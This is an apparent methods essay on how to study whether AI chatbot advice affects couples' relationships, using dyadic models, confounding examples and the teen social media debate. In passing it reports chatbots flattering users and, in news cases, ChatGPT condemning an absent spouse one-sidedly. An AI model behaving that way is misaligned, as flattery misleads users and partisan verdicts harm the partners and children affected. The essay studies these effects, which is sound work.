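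Fewer arguments are usually a good sign, but people also stop arguing out of fear. *How Happy Are You With Your Relationship?* (Körner and Gauglitz, 2026) tested a German satisfaction questionnaire on 1,526 people and found that satisfaction was lower where conflict was more frequent. Christensen's *Couple Questionnaire* (2009), a form for couples starting therapy, asks how often in the past year the respondent kept quiet "because I was afraid my partner might physically hurt me". A couple with few arguments and several such silences is worse off than a couple who bicker about the dishes. Chatbots could produce a milder kind of silence. *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) interviewed 26 young adults who had asked AI how to handle other people, and a few suspected that its tendency to avoid conflict hid deeper problems.

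Safety also matters when interpreting whether people follow advice. Many of the abuse survivors in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) found a chatbot's suggestions helpful but hesitated to act on them for fear of retaliation, which came up 72 times in their comments. One chatbot suggested getting a separate phone plan, and a participant replied that her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why. If researchers asked in a follow-up survey only whether she took the advice, they would not learn why she refused it, or what happened if she followed it.

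When a user stops asking friends for support, the friends may lose support too. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 young Americans to imagine how AI should help in situations such as a conflict, and identified discouraging reciprocity as one of the risks. A sister who never hears about the user's troubles may be slower to call about her own. The drop in comfort with asking friends for advice that Akbulut and colleagues observed could therefore also affect people outside the trial.

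Liking a chatbot's advice is not a relationship outcome. In *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice?*, Manchanda, Moharir and colleagues (2025) had people rate how satisfying, reliable and helpful they found the advice. Such ratings help a company judge its product, but Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the flattering chatbot more, so harmful advice could still get high ratings.

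For most studies, the best main outcome is both partners' satisfaction with the relationship, reported several months later. It changes slowly enough that one bad evening has little effect, and it can be measured in everyone. Researchers should report safety separately rather than average it with other outcomes, because slightly warmer feelings in a hundred couples do not make up for one assault. They should also record separations and ask both former partners some months later whether they feel safer and better off.

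### Satisfaction questionnaires

The Couples Satisfaction Index is one of the most widely used questionnaires, and its shortest version has four questions. The questions cover how happy the relationship is, how warm and comfortable it feels, how rewarding the partner is, and how satisfied the person is overall. Total scores range from 0 to 21. Christensen's *description, scoring & interpretation of couple therapy measures* (2010) gives an average of 16 and an SD of 4.7, and treats scores below 13.5 as a sign of distress. A difference of 0.2 SD, about the size of several effects in the chatbot trials, is 0.94 points on this scale, which is less than a one-step change in the answer to one question.

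The score describes one person's view of the relationship, so two partners can give very different scores without either being wrong, and researchers need both. A middling score can also mean several things. Someone who adores her partner but is also furious with him may get the same total as someone who hardly cares, although advice to spend a week apart could affect them quite differently. In *The positive and negative semantic dimensions of relationship satisfaction*, Mattson, Rogge and colleagues (2012) measured good and bad feelings about a relationship separately, and found that this added information beyond a 16-question version of the index.

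Quinn-Nilas (2022), in *Time for a Measurement Check-Up*, tested the index on 640 married Canadians aged 40 to 59 and found that it worked comparably across the groups he examined, including women and men. But he warns that an intervention can change answers to particular questions without changing satisfaction itself. For example, a chatbot that often talks about what people deserve from a partner might lower a user's rating of how rewarding the relationship is without changing the other three answers. Researchers can check for this by reporting each question separately.

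*A Rasch Analysis of the Couples Satisfaction Index*, a study of 186 people in intercultural relationships, found worrying signs that the questions worked differently by age, gender identity and country. Young adults are more likely than older people to ask chatbots for emotional support, so part of any gap in scores between users and non-users could come from how people of different ages answer. Random assignment would remove that problem, but a questionnaire about a romantic partner would still be unsuitable for studying a quarrel with a brother or a friend.

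### Divorce records

Divorce records are useful because they don't depend on how spouses describe their marriage to researchers, but they lag well behind the problems that lead to divorce. In England and Wales, spouses must wait 20 weeks after applying before they can seek a provisional order, then six more weeks before they can finalize the divorce. North Carolina requires a year of living apart before either spouse can file. A quarrel this winter might not appear in the statistics until 2028, and the chatbot involved will probably be obsolete by then.

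The records are also patchy. The American federal government stopped collecting detailed divorce records in 1996, and several states, including California, have gone years without supplying even an annual total. The Census Bureau partly fills the gap by asking a large sample of households whether anyone divorced in the past year. Changes in the law can also affect the number of divorces. England and Wales introduced no-fault divorce in April 2022, less than eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so anyone who attributes a change in divorces there to chatbots has to rule out the new law first.

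Courts do not record when unmarried partners break up or friendships end. Fu and colleagues note that friendships may end without either person discussing it, so even a careful interviewer may be unable to establish when one ended. Researchers could instead ask how often two friends are in touch and whether each would still call the other in an emergency. Divorce records remain useful as a check on married couples over many years, but they should not be the main measure.

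### Asking both people

Dyadic data come from both members of a pair. The usual way to analyse them is the actor-partner model, which Kenny (2015) explains in *Dyadic Analysis*. Take a couple and call the partners person 1 and person 2. Y1 is person 1's satisfaction, X1 is that person's own chatbot use, and X2 is the partner's use. For simplicity, X is 1 for someone who asks a chatbot about the couple's quarrels and 0 for someone who does not. Then:

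Y1 = a + b·X1 + c·X2 + e1

Y2 = a + b·X2 + c·X1 + e2

Here a is the average satisfaction in couples where neither partner uses a chatbot. The actor effect, b, is the difference in satisfaction associated with a person's own use, and the partner effect, c, is the difference associated with their partner's use. The terms e1 and e2 contain everything else that affects each partner's satisfaction.

If only person 1 uses a chatbot, X1 is 1 and X2 is 0. Person 1's expected satisfaction is then a + b and person 2's is a + c, so c measures the effect of person 1's chatbot use on person 2. Suppose that a is 70 out of 100, b is +2 and c is −5. Person 1 scores 72 and person 2 scores 65. Their average falls from 70 to 68.5, but a study that surveyed only chatbot users would report a gain of two points.

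A study that recruited only couples with exactly one user could not estimate b and c separately. It could compare 72 with 65 and find that b is seven points higher than c, but it could not tell whether the user had gained seven points, the partner had lost seven, or the gap came from a smaller gain and a smaller loss. Adding couples in which neither partner uses a chatbot solves the problem, because their average satisfaction gives the starting point, a.

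The two error terms are correlated because partners share a home, debts and children. Maroufizadeh, Hosseini and colleagues (2018), in *Application of the dyadic data analysis in behavioral medicine research*, studied 141 couples at an infertility clinic in Tehran and found a correlation of 0.42 between husbands' and wives' marital satisfaction. At that correlation, the 282 spouses give about as much information on average satisfaction as 199 unrelated people (282 ÷ 1.42). Software that treats the spouses as unrelated will therefore produce too many false positives for anything both spouses share, such as whether the couple uses a chatbot together.

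In the Tehran study, each extra point on an anxiety scale was associated with a drop of about 0.46 points in men's own satisfaction and 0.45 in women's. Each extra point in a wife's anxiety was also associated with a drop of 0.25 points in her husband's satisfaction, while the drop in wives' satisfaction associated with husbands' anxiety was 0.15 points and not statistically significant. Maroufizadeh and colleagues compared these two partner effects directly and found no significant difference, so the results don't establish that wives affect husbands but not the reverse. Researchers comparing the effects of men's and women's chatbot use could easily make the mistake of inferring a difference because one effect is significant and the other isn't.

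The basic model assumes that the two effects add up, so in the earlier example a couple who both consult chatbots would each score 67. An extra term, d·X1·X2, allows for the possibility that the effects don't add up. Research on pornography shows why this term could matter. In *But What's Your Partner Up to?*, Kohut, Dobson and colleagues (2021) analysed four samples of heterosexual couples and found that people who watched more pornography alone were less satisfied only if their partner watched little or none alone. Couples who watched together were more satisfied. Differences in sex drive statistically accounted for the mismatch in solitary use, so the mismatch may have been a sign of a problem rather than its cause. Likewise, if couples with one chatbot user are unhappy, the reason could be that one partner wants to talk about feelings and the other does not. Researchers should therefore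 ask whether people consult the chatbot alone, together or in secret.

Without random assignment, b and c describe associations, even though researchers call them effects. Repeated surveys help somewhat, because the version of the model described in *The Longitudinal Dyadic Associations Between Social Participation and Cognitive Function* accounts for each person's earlier score. This lets researchers examine whether satisfaction changed after chatbot use began.

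Getting both partners to answer is hard. In their largest sample of couples, Körner and Gauglitz kept 510 people and dropped 128 because their partner's data were missing. People whose partner won't fill in a five-minute form may well have worse relationships, and couples who split up during a study are especially likely to drop out. An invitation that mentions chatbot advice could also put someone at risk by revealing to a violent partner that they have been seeking help, so researchers should describe the study to both people in general terms and let each answer privately.

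### What interviews and divorce stories add

Interviews can reveal ways of using chatbots that a questionnaire would not anticipate. For *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) collected 90 prompts from 25 people who use AI for relationship advice, and interviewed 17 people. Users described trying to work around sycophancy and over-reliance, for example by rewording their prompts. Two people who ask equally often may therefore receive quite different advice, but a survey that measures only frequency will record the same exposure for both.

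Some of Wan and Hwang's interviewees turned to AI because friends took their side too readily. One of them, Kelly, said her female friends would quickly conclude that the man was no good, while she wanted an outside view. Her account is relevant to what people would do without chatbots, but her belief that the AI was objective doesn't show that it was. Chatbot users in Cheng and colleagues' study often failed to notice flattery.

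Journalists have found much worse cases. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Harrison Dupré spoke to more than a dozen people who said a chatbot had played a key part in ending a marriage or long relationship. In one recording, a woman driving with her wife and two small children asks ChatGPT aloud to judge their arguments as "a million therapists" would. The chatbot condemns the wife's behaviour and calls her request not to fight in front of the children "avoidance through boundaries". Another woman said her husband used ChatGPT's answers to resist what their counsellor told him, then refused to go back to counselling. In Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI*, a woman called Claire recalls that her boyfriend told the chatbot only the bad things, and eventually took their problems to it instead of to her.

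The recording is good evidence that a chatbot gave a one-sided verdict in front of the person it condemned. The stories also suggest survey questions, such as whether a partner has quoted a chatbot during an argument and whether the other person felt ganged up on. Case reports can show that something happens, and sometimes how, but not how often it happens or whether the couple would have stayed together without the chatbot. One husband in Harrison Dupré's article blamed ChatGPT after his marriage collapsed over about four weeks, but he and his wife had nearly separated in 2023.

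Coincidence alone would produce many such stories. The American states that report divorces record roughly 670,000 a year. According to Pew, 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. If that rate applied to married people too, and spouses' habits were unrelated, 19% of divorcing couples would include at least one such user. That comes to about 127,000 divorces a year even if chatbots had no effect. A reporter could therefore find a dozen such cases whether chatbots harmed relationships, helped them or made no difference.

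The sources also have reasons to tell the story in a particular way. Most of Harrison Dupré's interviewees were in divorce proceedings, often with a custody dispute, and her article mostly presents one spouse's account. She acknowledges that some of these relationships may have been bad and the advice to leave sound. The accounts may still be true, but they have the same weakness as the chatbot's advice, because both rely on one person's version of events.

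### Evidence that chatbots can help

A couple who make up after asking a chatbot for advice have no court case and little reason to call a journalist, so news reports will miss many benefits. About half of Wan and Hwang's interviewees said AI had helped their relationships, while the other half saw little or no effect. One, Coco, had lost all her money to a scam and felt that her parents blamed her. The AI suggested that they had probably spoken out of concern. She later explained her feelings to them, the tension eased, and she now tells them more. Kelly nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, an example of a positive spillover. These accounts have much the same limits as the divorce stories. The interviewees were volunteers, 21 of the 26 were Chinese, and the researchers did not interview the other people in the quarrels.

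A small randomized trial provides firmer evidence. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) assigned 36 couples to talk with help from one of three chatbots. The first only asked questions designed to build intimacy. The second also encouraged each partner and offered choices about what to share. The third did all this and prompted the partners to support each other. The second and third both led people to open up more, but only the third reliably increased closeness.

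That difference is useful for choosing outcomes, because two quite different chatbots would have looked equally good in a trial that measured only how much people disclosed. The result does not show that ordinary chatbots help couples in a quarrel, because both partners took part, the topic was intimacy rather than conflict, and an even split would leave only 12 couples in each group. Ordinary chatbots can play a similar role, though. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a reporter and her boyfriend used ChatGPT as a mediator during a spat about his anxious thoughts. Unlike in the private late-night conversation, each partner could correct what the other told it.

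Some measures make improvement harder to see than damage. On the four-question satisfaction index, the average person in a couple scores 16 out of 21. From there, a score can fall by more than three standard deviations but rise by only about one, so a trial among happy couples could miss real gains. Adding a separate measure of positive feelings or recruiting more struggling couples would help. Survey questions should also allow for both improvement and damage, for example by asking whether a conversation with a chatbot made it easier or harder to talk to the other person.

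Surveys can also miss benefits if people stop using a chatbot after it helps them. Wan and Hwang found that people who thought AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time, some because they had learned to handle conflicts themselves. Those who saw little effect mostly wanted to keep using it. A survey that compared current users with everyone else would count some of the people the chatbot had helped most as non-users, and could make helpful advice look useless or even harmful. Asking about past use too would reduce this error, though people may misremember it.

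## Can surveys separate the effect of advice from the troubles that prompt it?

Couples in trouble are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice, and researchers can correct for that only to the extent that they know how troubled the relationship was before either partner asked.

Suppose a fifth of 10,000 fictional couples are in crisis. One partner asks a chatbot for advice in 40% of the crisis couples and 5% of the calm ones. The advice has no effect, so 15% of the crisis couples and 2% of the calm ones separate within a year, whether or not they ask.

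| | Couples who asked | Of these, parted | Couples who did not ask | Of these, parted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 800 | 120 (15%) | 1,200 | 180 (15%) |
| Calm | 400 | 8 (2%) | 7,600 | 152 (2%) |
| All | 1,200 | 128 (10.7%) | 8,800 | 332 (3.8%) |

In this hypothetical example, couples who asked the chatbot for advice break up almost three times as often as the others, even though it harmed nobody, because two-thirds of them were already in crisis, compared with 14% of the couples who did not ask. This confounding by need can also hide a benefit. If the advice halved the risk of breaking up for every couple who asked, 5.3% of them would still break up, compared with 3.8% of the rest, so a very helpful chatbot would look harmful.

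To correct for this, researchers can compare crisis couples with other crisis couples and calm couples with other calm ones. This removes all of the false difference if they know which couples are in crisis. But suppose they use a survey question that identifies 70% of the crisis couples and wrongly flags 10% of the calm ones. Comparing couples who gave the same answer, then averaging the results, removes only about a third of the false difference. With a question that identifies 90% and wrongly flags 5%, the same method removes about two-thirds. Results reported as "adjusted for relationship quality" may therefore still contain most of the false difference or very little of it.

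### Did the depression or the social media come first?

Studies of teenagers have the same weakness. A girl may become depressed because she spends her evenings on social media, or she may spend them there because she is depressed and no longer feels like seeing anyone. Haidt, his colleague Zach Rausch, and Twenge argue that heavy use often comes first, and they have gathered studies on the question in a shared document since 2019. *The great rewiring*, Odgers's (2024) review of Haidt's book, takes the opposite view and calls his claim of an epidemic caused by digital technology "not supported by science".

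To find out which comes first, researchers survey the same teenagers repeatedly. They often use a cross-lagged model, which in its simplest form consists of two equations:

depression this year = a × depression last year + b × use last year + error

use this year = c × use last year + d × depression last year + error

If b is positive and d is zero, heavy users become more depressed than their earlier symptoms would suggest, as Haidt expects. If d is positive and b is zero, depressed teenagers go on to use social media more, as Odgers expects. If both are positive, social media use and depression may each increase the other.

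Odgers's review cited *The Longitudinal Association Between Social-Media Use and Depressive Symptoms Among Adolescents* (Heffer and colleagues, 2019), which followed 594 adolescents for two years and 1,132 undergraduates for six. Among adolescent girls, depression predicted later use, with an estimate of 0.13, but use did not predict later depression. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a review in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, notes that among boys the estimate from use to later depression was slightly larger, at 0.145. Its 95% confidence interval began at exactly zero, so it just missed statistical significance. The objection is fair, because an estimate of that size that narrowly misses significance is poor evidence that use has no effect.

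Odgers later cited a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues that included 24 studies following people over time. According to After Babel, it found almost no association with psychological distress in either direction, with correlations of −0.04 from social media use to later distress and 0.00 from distress to later use. These figures support neither Haidt's position nor the claim that distress comes first.

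Haidt's side relies more on a study by Riehm and colleagues of 6,595 American adolescents. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media were 1.6 times as likely as non-users to have problems such as depression and anxiety later (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.31). The researchers used the first survey to measure earlier mental health, the second to measure social media use and the third to measure later problems, which makes it less likely that depression led to the social media use. But suppose a boy's parents split up between the first and second surveys. He might spend more time on social media and become depressed some months later, and his depression would look like an effect of social media.

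### Comparing people and following one person

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot about her relationship twice in a typical month and rates the relationship 80 out of 100, while Ben asks ten times and rates his 60. The person who asks more is less happy, but when either of them asks more than usual, their rating the next month is three points above their own average. This within-person effect, meaning how a person's outcome changes when their own exposure changes, comes closer to showing what the advice does than the comparison between people, which mostly shows who asks.

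The simple cross-lagged model blends the two. A version with random intercepts separates them by first splitting every score:

score in a given year = the person's own average + that year's departure from it

Researchers then apply the two equations to the departures alone. The new b measures whether a teenager who uses social media more than she usually does is more depressed than usual a year later. In the older model, b can be positive simply because some children have both more phone use and worsening depression for reasons that last throughout the study, such as a difficult home.

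Comparing each teenager with herself over time can give a different result from comparing teenagers with one another. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms* (Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues, 2020) describes an eight-year study by Coyne and colleagues in which teenagers who spent more time on social media were more depressed than those who spent less. The link disappeared when the researchers compared each teenager with herself. Puukko and colleagues used a random-intercept model on 2,891 Finnish adolescents and found that depression predicted small increases in social media use, but not the reverse. They called these links very small and somewhat inconsistent over time.

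The researchers' questions covered active use, such as chatting and sharing photos, and largely left out hours of scrolling through strangers' videos. After Babel compares this to studying sugar by asking only about fruit. The sample also provides less information about change than its size suggests, because 1,145 participants answered only once. The researchers did run a check on the 684 who had answered at least three times.

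Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, used the same kind of model on 11,876 American children, followed for three years from age 9 or 10, and found the opposite. Using social media more than their own average predicted more depressive symptoms a year later. This held in the second and third years (standardised estimates of 0.07 and 0.09) but not in the first. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use. The children who used social media most over the whole period were not more depressed overall, so a study that only compared children with each other would have missed the pattern.

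Parents rated the children's symptoms while the children estimated their own use, so a gloomy child could not distort both answers, although parents may miss unhappiness that a child hides. Average use rose from about seven minutes a day at the start to only 73 minutes by the end, so the result applies more to children taking up social media than to 16-year-olds who have used it for years. Nagata and colleagues also cite an Australian study of 10- to 17-year-olds that used the same kind of model and found no link in either direction.

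After Babel concludes that three strong studies found social media use coming before depression and not the reverse. By its own descriptions, though, only Nagata's team tested both directions. Riehm's team tested only whether use predicts later problems, and Grund and Luciana, who drew on the same group of children as Nagata's team, tested only whether earlier problems predict use. Neither side has shown that the link generally runs one way, and it may well differ with age and with what teenagers do online. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* suggests that it differs with what they do online, because the young adolescents whose symptoms grew were those who reacted most strongly to seeing people better off than themselves.

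Random intercepts can hide the effects of steady use, which matters especially for Haidt's argument. A girl who spends four hours a day on social media every year never departs from her own average. If those hours keep her more miserable than she would otherwise have been, the harm becomes part of her average and b does not capture it. The same would happen with a man who has asked a chatbot about every quarrel since his wedding. Researchers should therefore report both comparisons and recruit some people before they start asking chatbots for advice.

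### What diaries can add

A yearly survey can't track a quarrel that lasts two days. Researchers could instead ask both partners every evening for several weeks whether they argued, how serious the argument was, whether either asked anyone for advice, and how they feel about each other now. They could then compare the arguments when a person asked a chatbot for advice with those when the same person didn't. The person's age, temperament and general state of their relationship are much the same on both kinds of evening, so they can't explain a difference in how the partners feel afterward.

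A woman's arguments with her partner differ in how serious they are. If she asks a chatbot about three out of ten, they may be the three worst. Having her rate how serious each argument was will help, but she may do so after the chatbot has told her that her partner was disrespectful, which could affect her rating. A short questionnaire straight after the argument, before she asks anyone for advice, would avoid that, though few people will fill one in while they are angry.

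Other things also change from one evening to the next, such as whether her partner has been drinking or her sister picks up the phone. A six-week diary could show whether advice delays an apology, but it would miss a slow loss of trust over two years, so diaries are better suited to studying the early steps towards relational harm than the harm itself.

### When people misreport what they do

All these methods depend on knowing how much people use a technology, and for years most researchers just asked them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons between people's reports of their media use and electronic logs. The average correlation was 0.38. Average reported use fell within 5% of average logged use in only three of the 49 comparisons of averages, and overestimates were as common as underestimates. Questionnaires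 about problematic use correlated even more weakly with the logs, at 0.25.

Random errors make a real link look weaker. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences rather than error, on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the distortion is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If logs were perfect and people's errors were random, a correlation of 0.38 between self-reports and logs would mean that self-reports have a reliability of 0.38², or about 0.14. With a depression questionnaire whose reliability is 0.8, a true correlation of 0.20 between use and depression would then appear as 0.07. This calculation is pessimistic because logs can miss a second device and may cover a different week. Still, a tiny correlation with self-reported screen time cannot show that the true link is tiny.

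Some errors in self-reported use are systematic, so the formula, which assumes random error, no longer applies. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, a study of 319 students, women overestimated their daily use by 58 minutes on average and men by 22. Since young women also report more depression than young men, this difference alone could create or inflate a link between reported use and depression in a sample that combines them. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites research in which people who were more depressed or lonely reported their use less accurately.

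*Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compares self-reports with phone logs from 495 adolescents. The adolescents' estimates of their social media use over the past year correlated slightly with symptoms such as depression and anxiety, but their logged use did not. Unhappy teenagers may overestimate how much they use their phones. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* reports that studies using logs typically find weak or no correlations. Errors in self-reports can therefore hide a real link or create a false one, and a correlation alone does not show which has happened.

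Orben and Przybylski tried to reduce the error with time-use diaries, in which teenagers record what they did on a particular day. *Improving Measurement*, the version of this work in Orben's thesis, covers 17,247 adolescents in Ireland, the United States and the United Kingdom. The Irish teenagers chose from 21 activities for each 15-minute period. Orben explored the Irish and American data first, running many defensible versions of the analysis, and then tested the resulting hypotheses on the British data in a preregistered study. She found little evidence of a substantial negative link between technology use and well-being, even for use in the last half-hour before bed.

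The diaries are better evidence than a guess about a typical week, but they don't settle the dispute. Too few teenagers recorded any single activity, so Orben combined the activities, and the Irish total includes television and phone calls as well as social networking. The diaries also covered only one or two days, which reveals little about a person's habits. Because she compared teenagers with each other rather than following each one over time, the diaries cannot show whether mood affected use.

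Researchers studying conflict advice could ask people whether they consulted ChatGPT about last night's argument. People may well remember that even if they can't say how many minutes they spend using it. In the trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people's estimates of their daily AI use did not predict how much stopping reduced their loneliness, but the age of their account did.

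### What studies of AI companions have found

In the best-known long survey of chatbots and loneliness, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) questioned 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants reported using chatbots for social purposes, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Those purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

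Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, which is direct evidence that need drives use. Greater use also predicted more emotional isolation afterwards. However, they measured isolation with a single question. On their broader measure of social connection, low connection predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection.

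In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbots affect passing feelings of isolation more than people's stable view of their social lives. That may be right, but a single question is also noisier than a longer scale. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

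The researchers checked one important source of confounding by asking about major life events. Break-ups tended to lower people's sense of connection but did not predict more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the results. But a list of life events would miss a relationship that is getting worse without ending, which could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot. The survey also combined advice with companionship, so the results can't separate their effects.

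*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How heavily people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. People who were still heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The researchers propose that chatbots displace human company, but they measured current use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people who see few friends may equally turn to Character.AI. Those who returned for the second survey had also started out with lower well-being than those who dropped out, a difference the researchers tried to correct for statistically.

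Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to look for changes in the people who took up Replika, a companion chatbot. They matched 1,984 Replika users with people whose earlier posts were similar, and compared the year before each user's first post in a Replika forum with the year after. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change that would probably have happened anyway:

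estimated effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts rose among Replika users relative to all three comparison groups: users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI. Other results depended on the comparison group. Replika users posted less often relative to general-chatbot users but more often relative to voice-assistant users, and both differences were statistically significant.

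The method removes differences between people that don't change over time, such as a lifelong tendency to write gloomy posts, but not the effects of a bereavement or divorce that led someone to download Replika that month. The date of a first forum post may also come long after the first conversation with the chatbot. The consistent rise in lonely language is a reason for concern, but we would expect the same rise if people joined a Replika forum when their lives were getting worse.

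Surveys don't even agree on whether chatbot use goes with more loneliness or less. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, people who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties. Chatbots may help isolated older people, or the more outgoing among them may be more willing to try chatbots.

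*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The type of conversation they were assigned had no significant effect on loneliness or socialising, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. A survey would have detected only the second pattern, and people might have read it as harm. The trial had no group without a chatbot, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games among 183 people over three weeks and found no significant effect on their social health or relationships. A sample of that size could have missed a small effect, and three weeks may be too short for harm to appear.

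Dunn's group has also run a trial, described in the Association for Psychological Science article, in which half the participants used AI to prepare for a tough conversation they needed to have and the rest used it for something irrelevant. Those who prepared with AI were more likely to have the conversation. In an ordinary survey, this benefit could look like harm, because chatbot users would report more difficult conversations with the people close to them.

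### Which remedies would work for conflict advice?

It would help most to measure conflict before couples seek advice. Researchers could recruit couples in which neither partner has yet asked a chatbot about the relationship, question both every month, and wait for some of them to start. Asking both partners should identify more of the troubled couples, and the fictional example shows how much that matters. If researchers instead adjust for quarrels measured after the advice, and the chatbot has made those quarrels worse, they will remove part of the harm they are looking for. Chat logs can't replace the earlier surveys because they cover only the quarrels of people who asked a chatbot.

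Researchers could also compare people who asked a chatbot with people who asked a friend, a counsellor or an internet forum, since both groups had a problem they wanted to discuss. Suppose that in another 10,000 fictional couples, again with a fifth in crisis, 40% of the crisis couples and 5% of the calm ones ask friends for advice, which also has no effect. Then 10.7% of the couples who asked friends break up, the same as for chatbots, and the false difference disappears. If people also ask friends about minor irritations, so that 30% of crisis couples and 10% of calm ones ask, the figure is 7.6% and some of the false difference remains.

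People may also choose a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask, or because they are ashamed of what happened. So researchers should ask who else each person could have turned to. Even then, the comparison can only show whether a chatbot's advice does more damage than a sister's, not whether someone would have been better off asking nobody.

Researchers can test whether these corrections worked by looking at an outcome the advice could not have affected. Epidemiologists have done this with flu vaccines. In 2006, Jackson and colleagues reported that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die than unvaccinated ones even before flu season began. The vaccine could not have been preventing flu deaths then, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated.

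Researchers can run the equivalent test on couples by comparing how much they quarrelled in the year before any of them asked a chatbot for advice. If couples who later asked were already quarrelling more than apparently similar couples who never did, the adjustment has failed. Passing the test is less informative, because a crisis that began just before a couple asked for advice won't show up in the previous year's quarrels.

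Finally, researchers can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a result. VanderWeele and Ding's E-value does this from the risk ratio (RR), the risk among people who asked divided by the risk among those who didn't:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the fictional example, RR is 2.83 and E is 5.1. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were about five times as common among couples who asked and made parting about five times as likely. One of these figures can be somewhat lower if the other is higher. Being in crisis is 4.9 times as common among the couples who asked and makes parting 7.5 times as likely, which is enough to explain the whole difference.

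Riehm and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.6 among heavy social media users, which gives an E of only 2.6. Relationship trouble could easily be that strongly linked to both asking for advice and breaking up. So a survey in which chatbot users broke up 1.6 times as often as other people would be weak evidence of harm, unless the researchers had measured earlier conflict well. A tenfold difference would be much harder to explain away, because E would be 19.5.

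## Why did the same survey data give opposite answers about teenagers?

Between 2019 and 2022, two groups of psychologists analysed the same three surveys of teenagers and reached opposite conclusions. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that the link between digital technology and well-being was negative but too small to justify a change in policy. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues found a substantial link between social media and poor mental health among girls. The groups made different choices about what to count as technology, whose well-being to look at and what to adjust for. These choices, rather than faulty arithmetic, explain the disagreement, because Haidt's group got Orben and Przybylski's results exactly when it made the same choices. Anyone who surveys people about AI conflict advice will have to make the same decisions.

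### Running every defensible analysis

A researcher analysing a large survey has to decide which questions measure well-being, whether television counts as technology, and which differences between teenagers to adjust for. If she tries several combinations and publishes the most striking result, perhaps without realising that she selected it, she may report a link that other reasonable choices would have shrunk or erased.

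*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed running every defensible version of an analysis and showing all the results together. Each complete version is a specification, and the method is called specification curve analysis. Sara Steegen, Andrew Gelman and colleagues introduced a similar method, multiverse analysis, at about the same time. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) lists another, which Patel and colleagues named "vibration of effects".

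Orben describes the method's first test case in *Improving Transparency*, the thesis version of her 2019 study with Przybylski. A well-known paper had argued that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the storm data. Most of these analyses also linked feminine names to more deaths, but few of the results were statistically significant, and together they looked much like results from data in which names made no difference.

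Orben and Przybylski's smallest analysis shows the steps. It used the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which asks American high-school students five questions about sadness and suicide. A researcher can use any one of the five or any combination, which gives 31 possibilities (2⁵ − 1). She can average the answers or count anyone who said yes at least once, which makes 62. She can look at television, at electronic devices or at the average of the two, and she can include control variables or leave them out:

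62 outcomes × 3 measures of technology × 2 choices about controls = 372 specifications

By this count, 30 of the 372 are repeats, because averaging a single answer gives the same result as counting it. The repeats do little harm here, but the originators asked for a list without redundant entries.

The researcher then runs all 372 as regressions. Each regression finds the straight line that best predicts well-being from technology use. The line's slope, β, is the change in well-being, in standard deviations (SDs), that goes with one SD more technology use. She sorts the slopes from most negative to most positive and plots them as a curve. Rows of dots underneath show which choices produced each estimate, so a reader can see, for example, whether the television results cluster at one end.

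Counting the significant results would not show whether the curve as a whole could be luck, since all 372 come from the same teenagers. Orben and Przybylski therefore built datasets with no association in them:

new well-being score = actual well-being score − β × technology use

500 times for each survey, they drew teenagers at random from this altered dataset, allowing the same teenager to come up more than once, and recalculated the whole curve. None of the 500 curves had a median as far from zero as the real one, so chance is a very poor explanation for the association they found.

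### What the full curves contained

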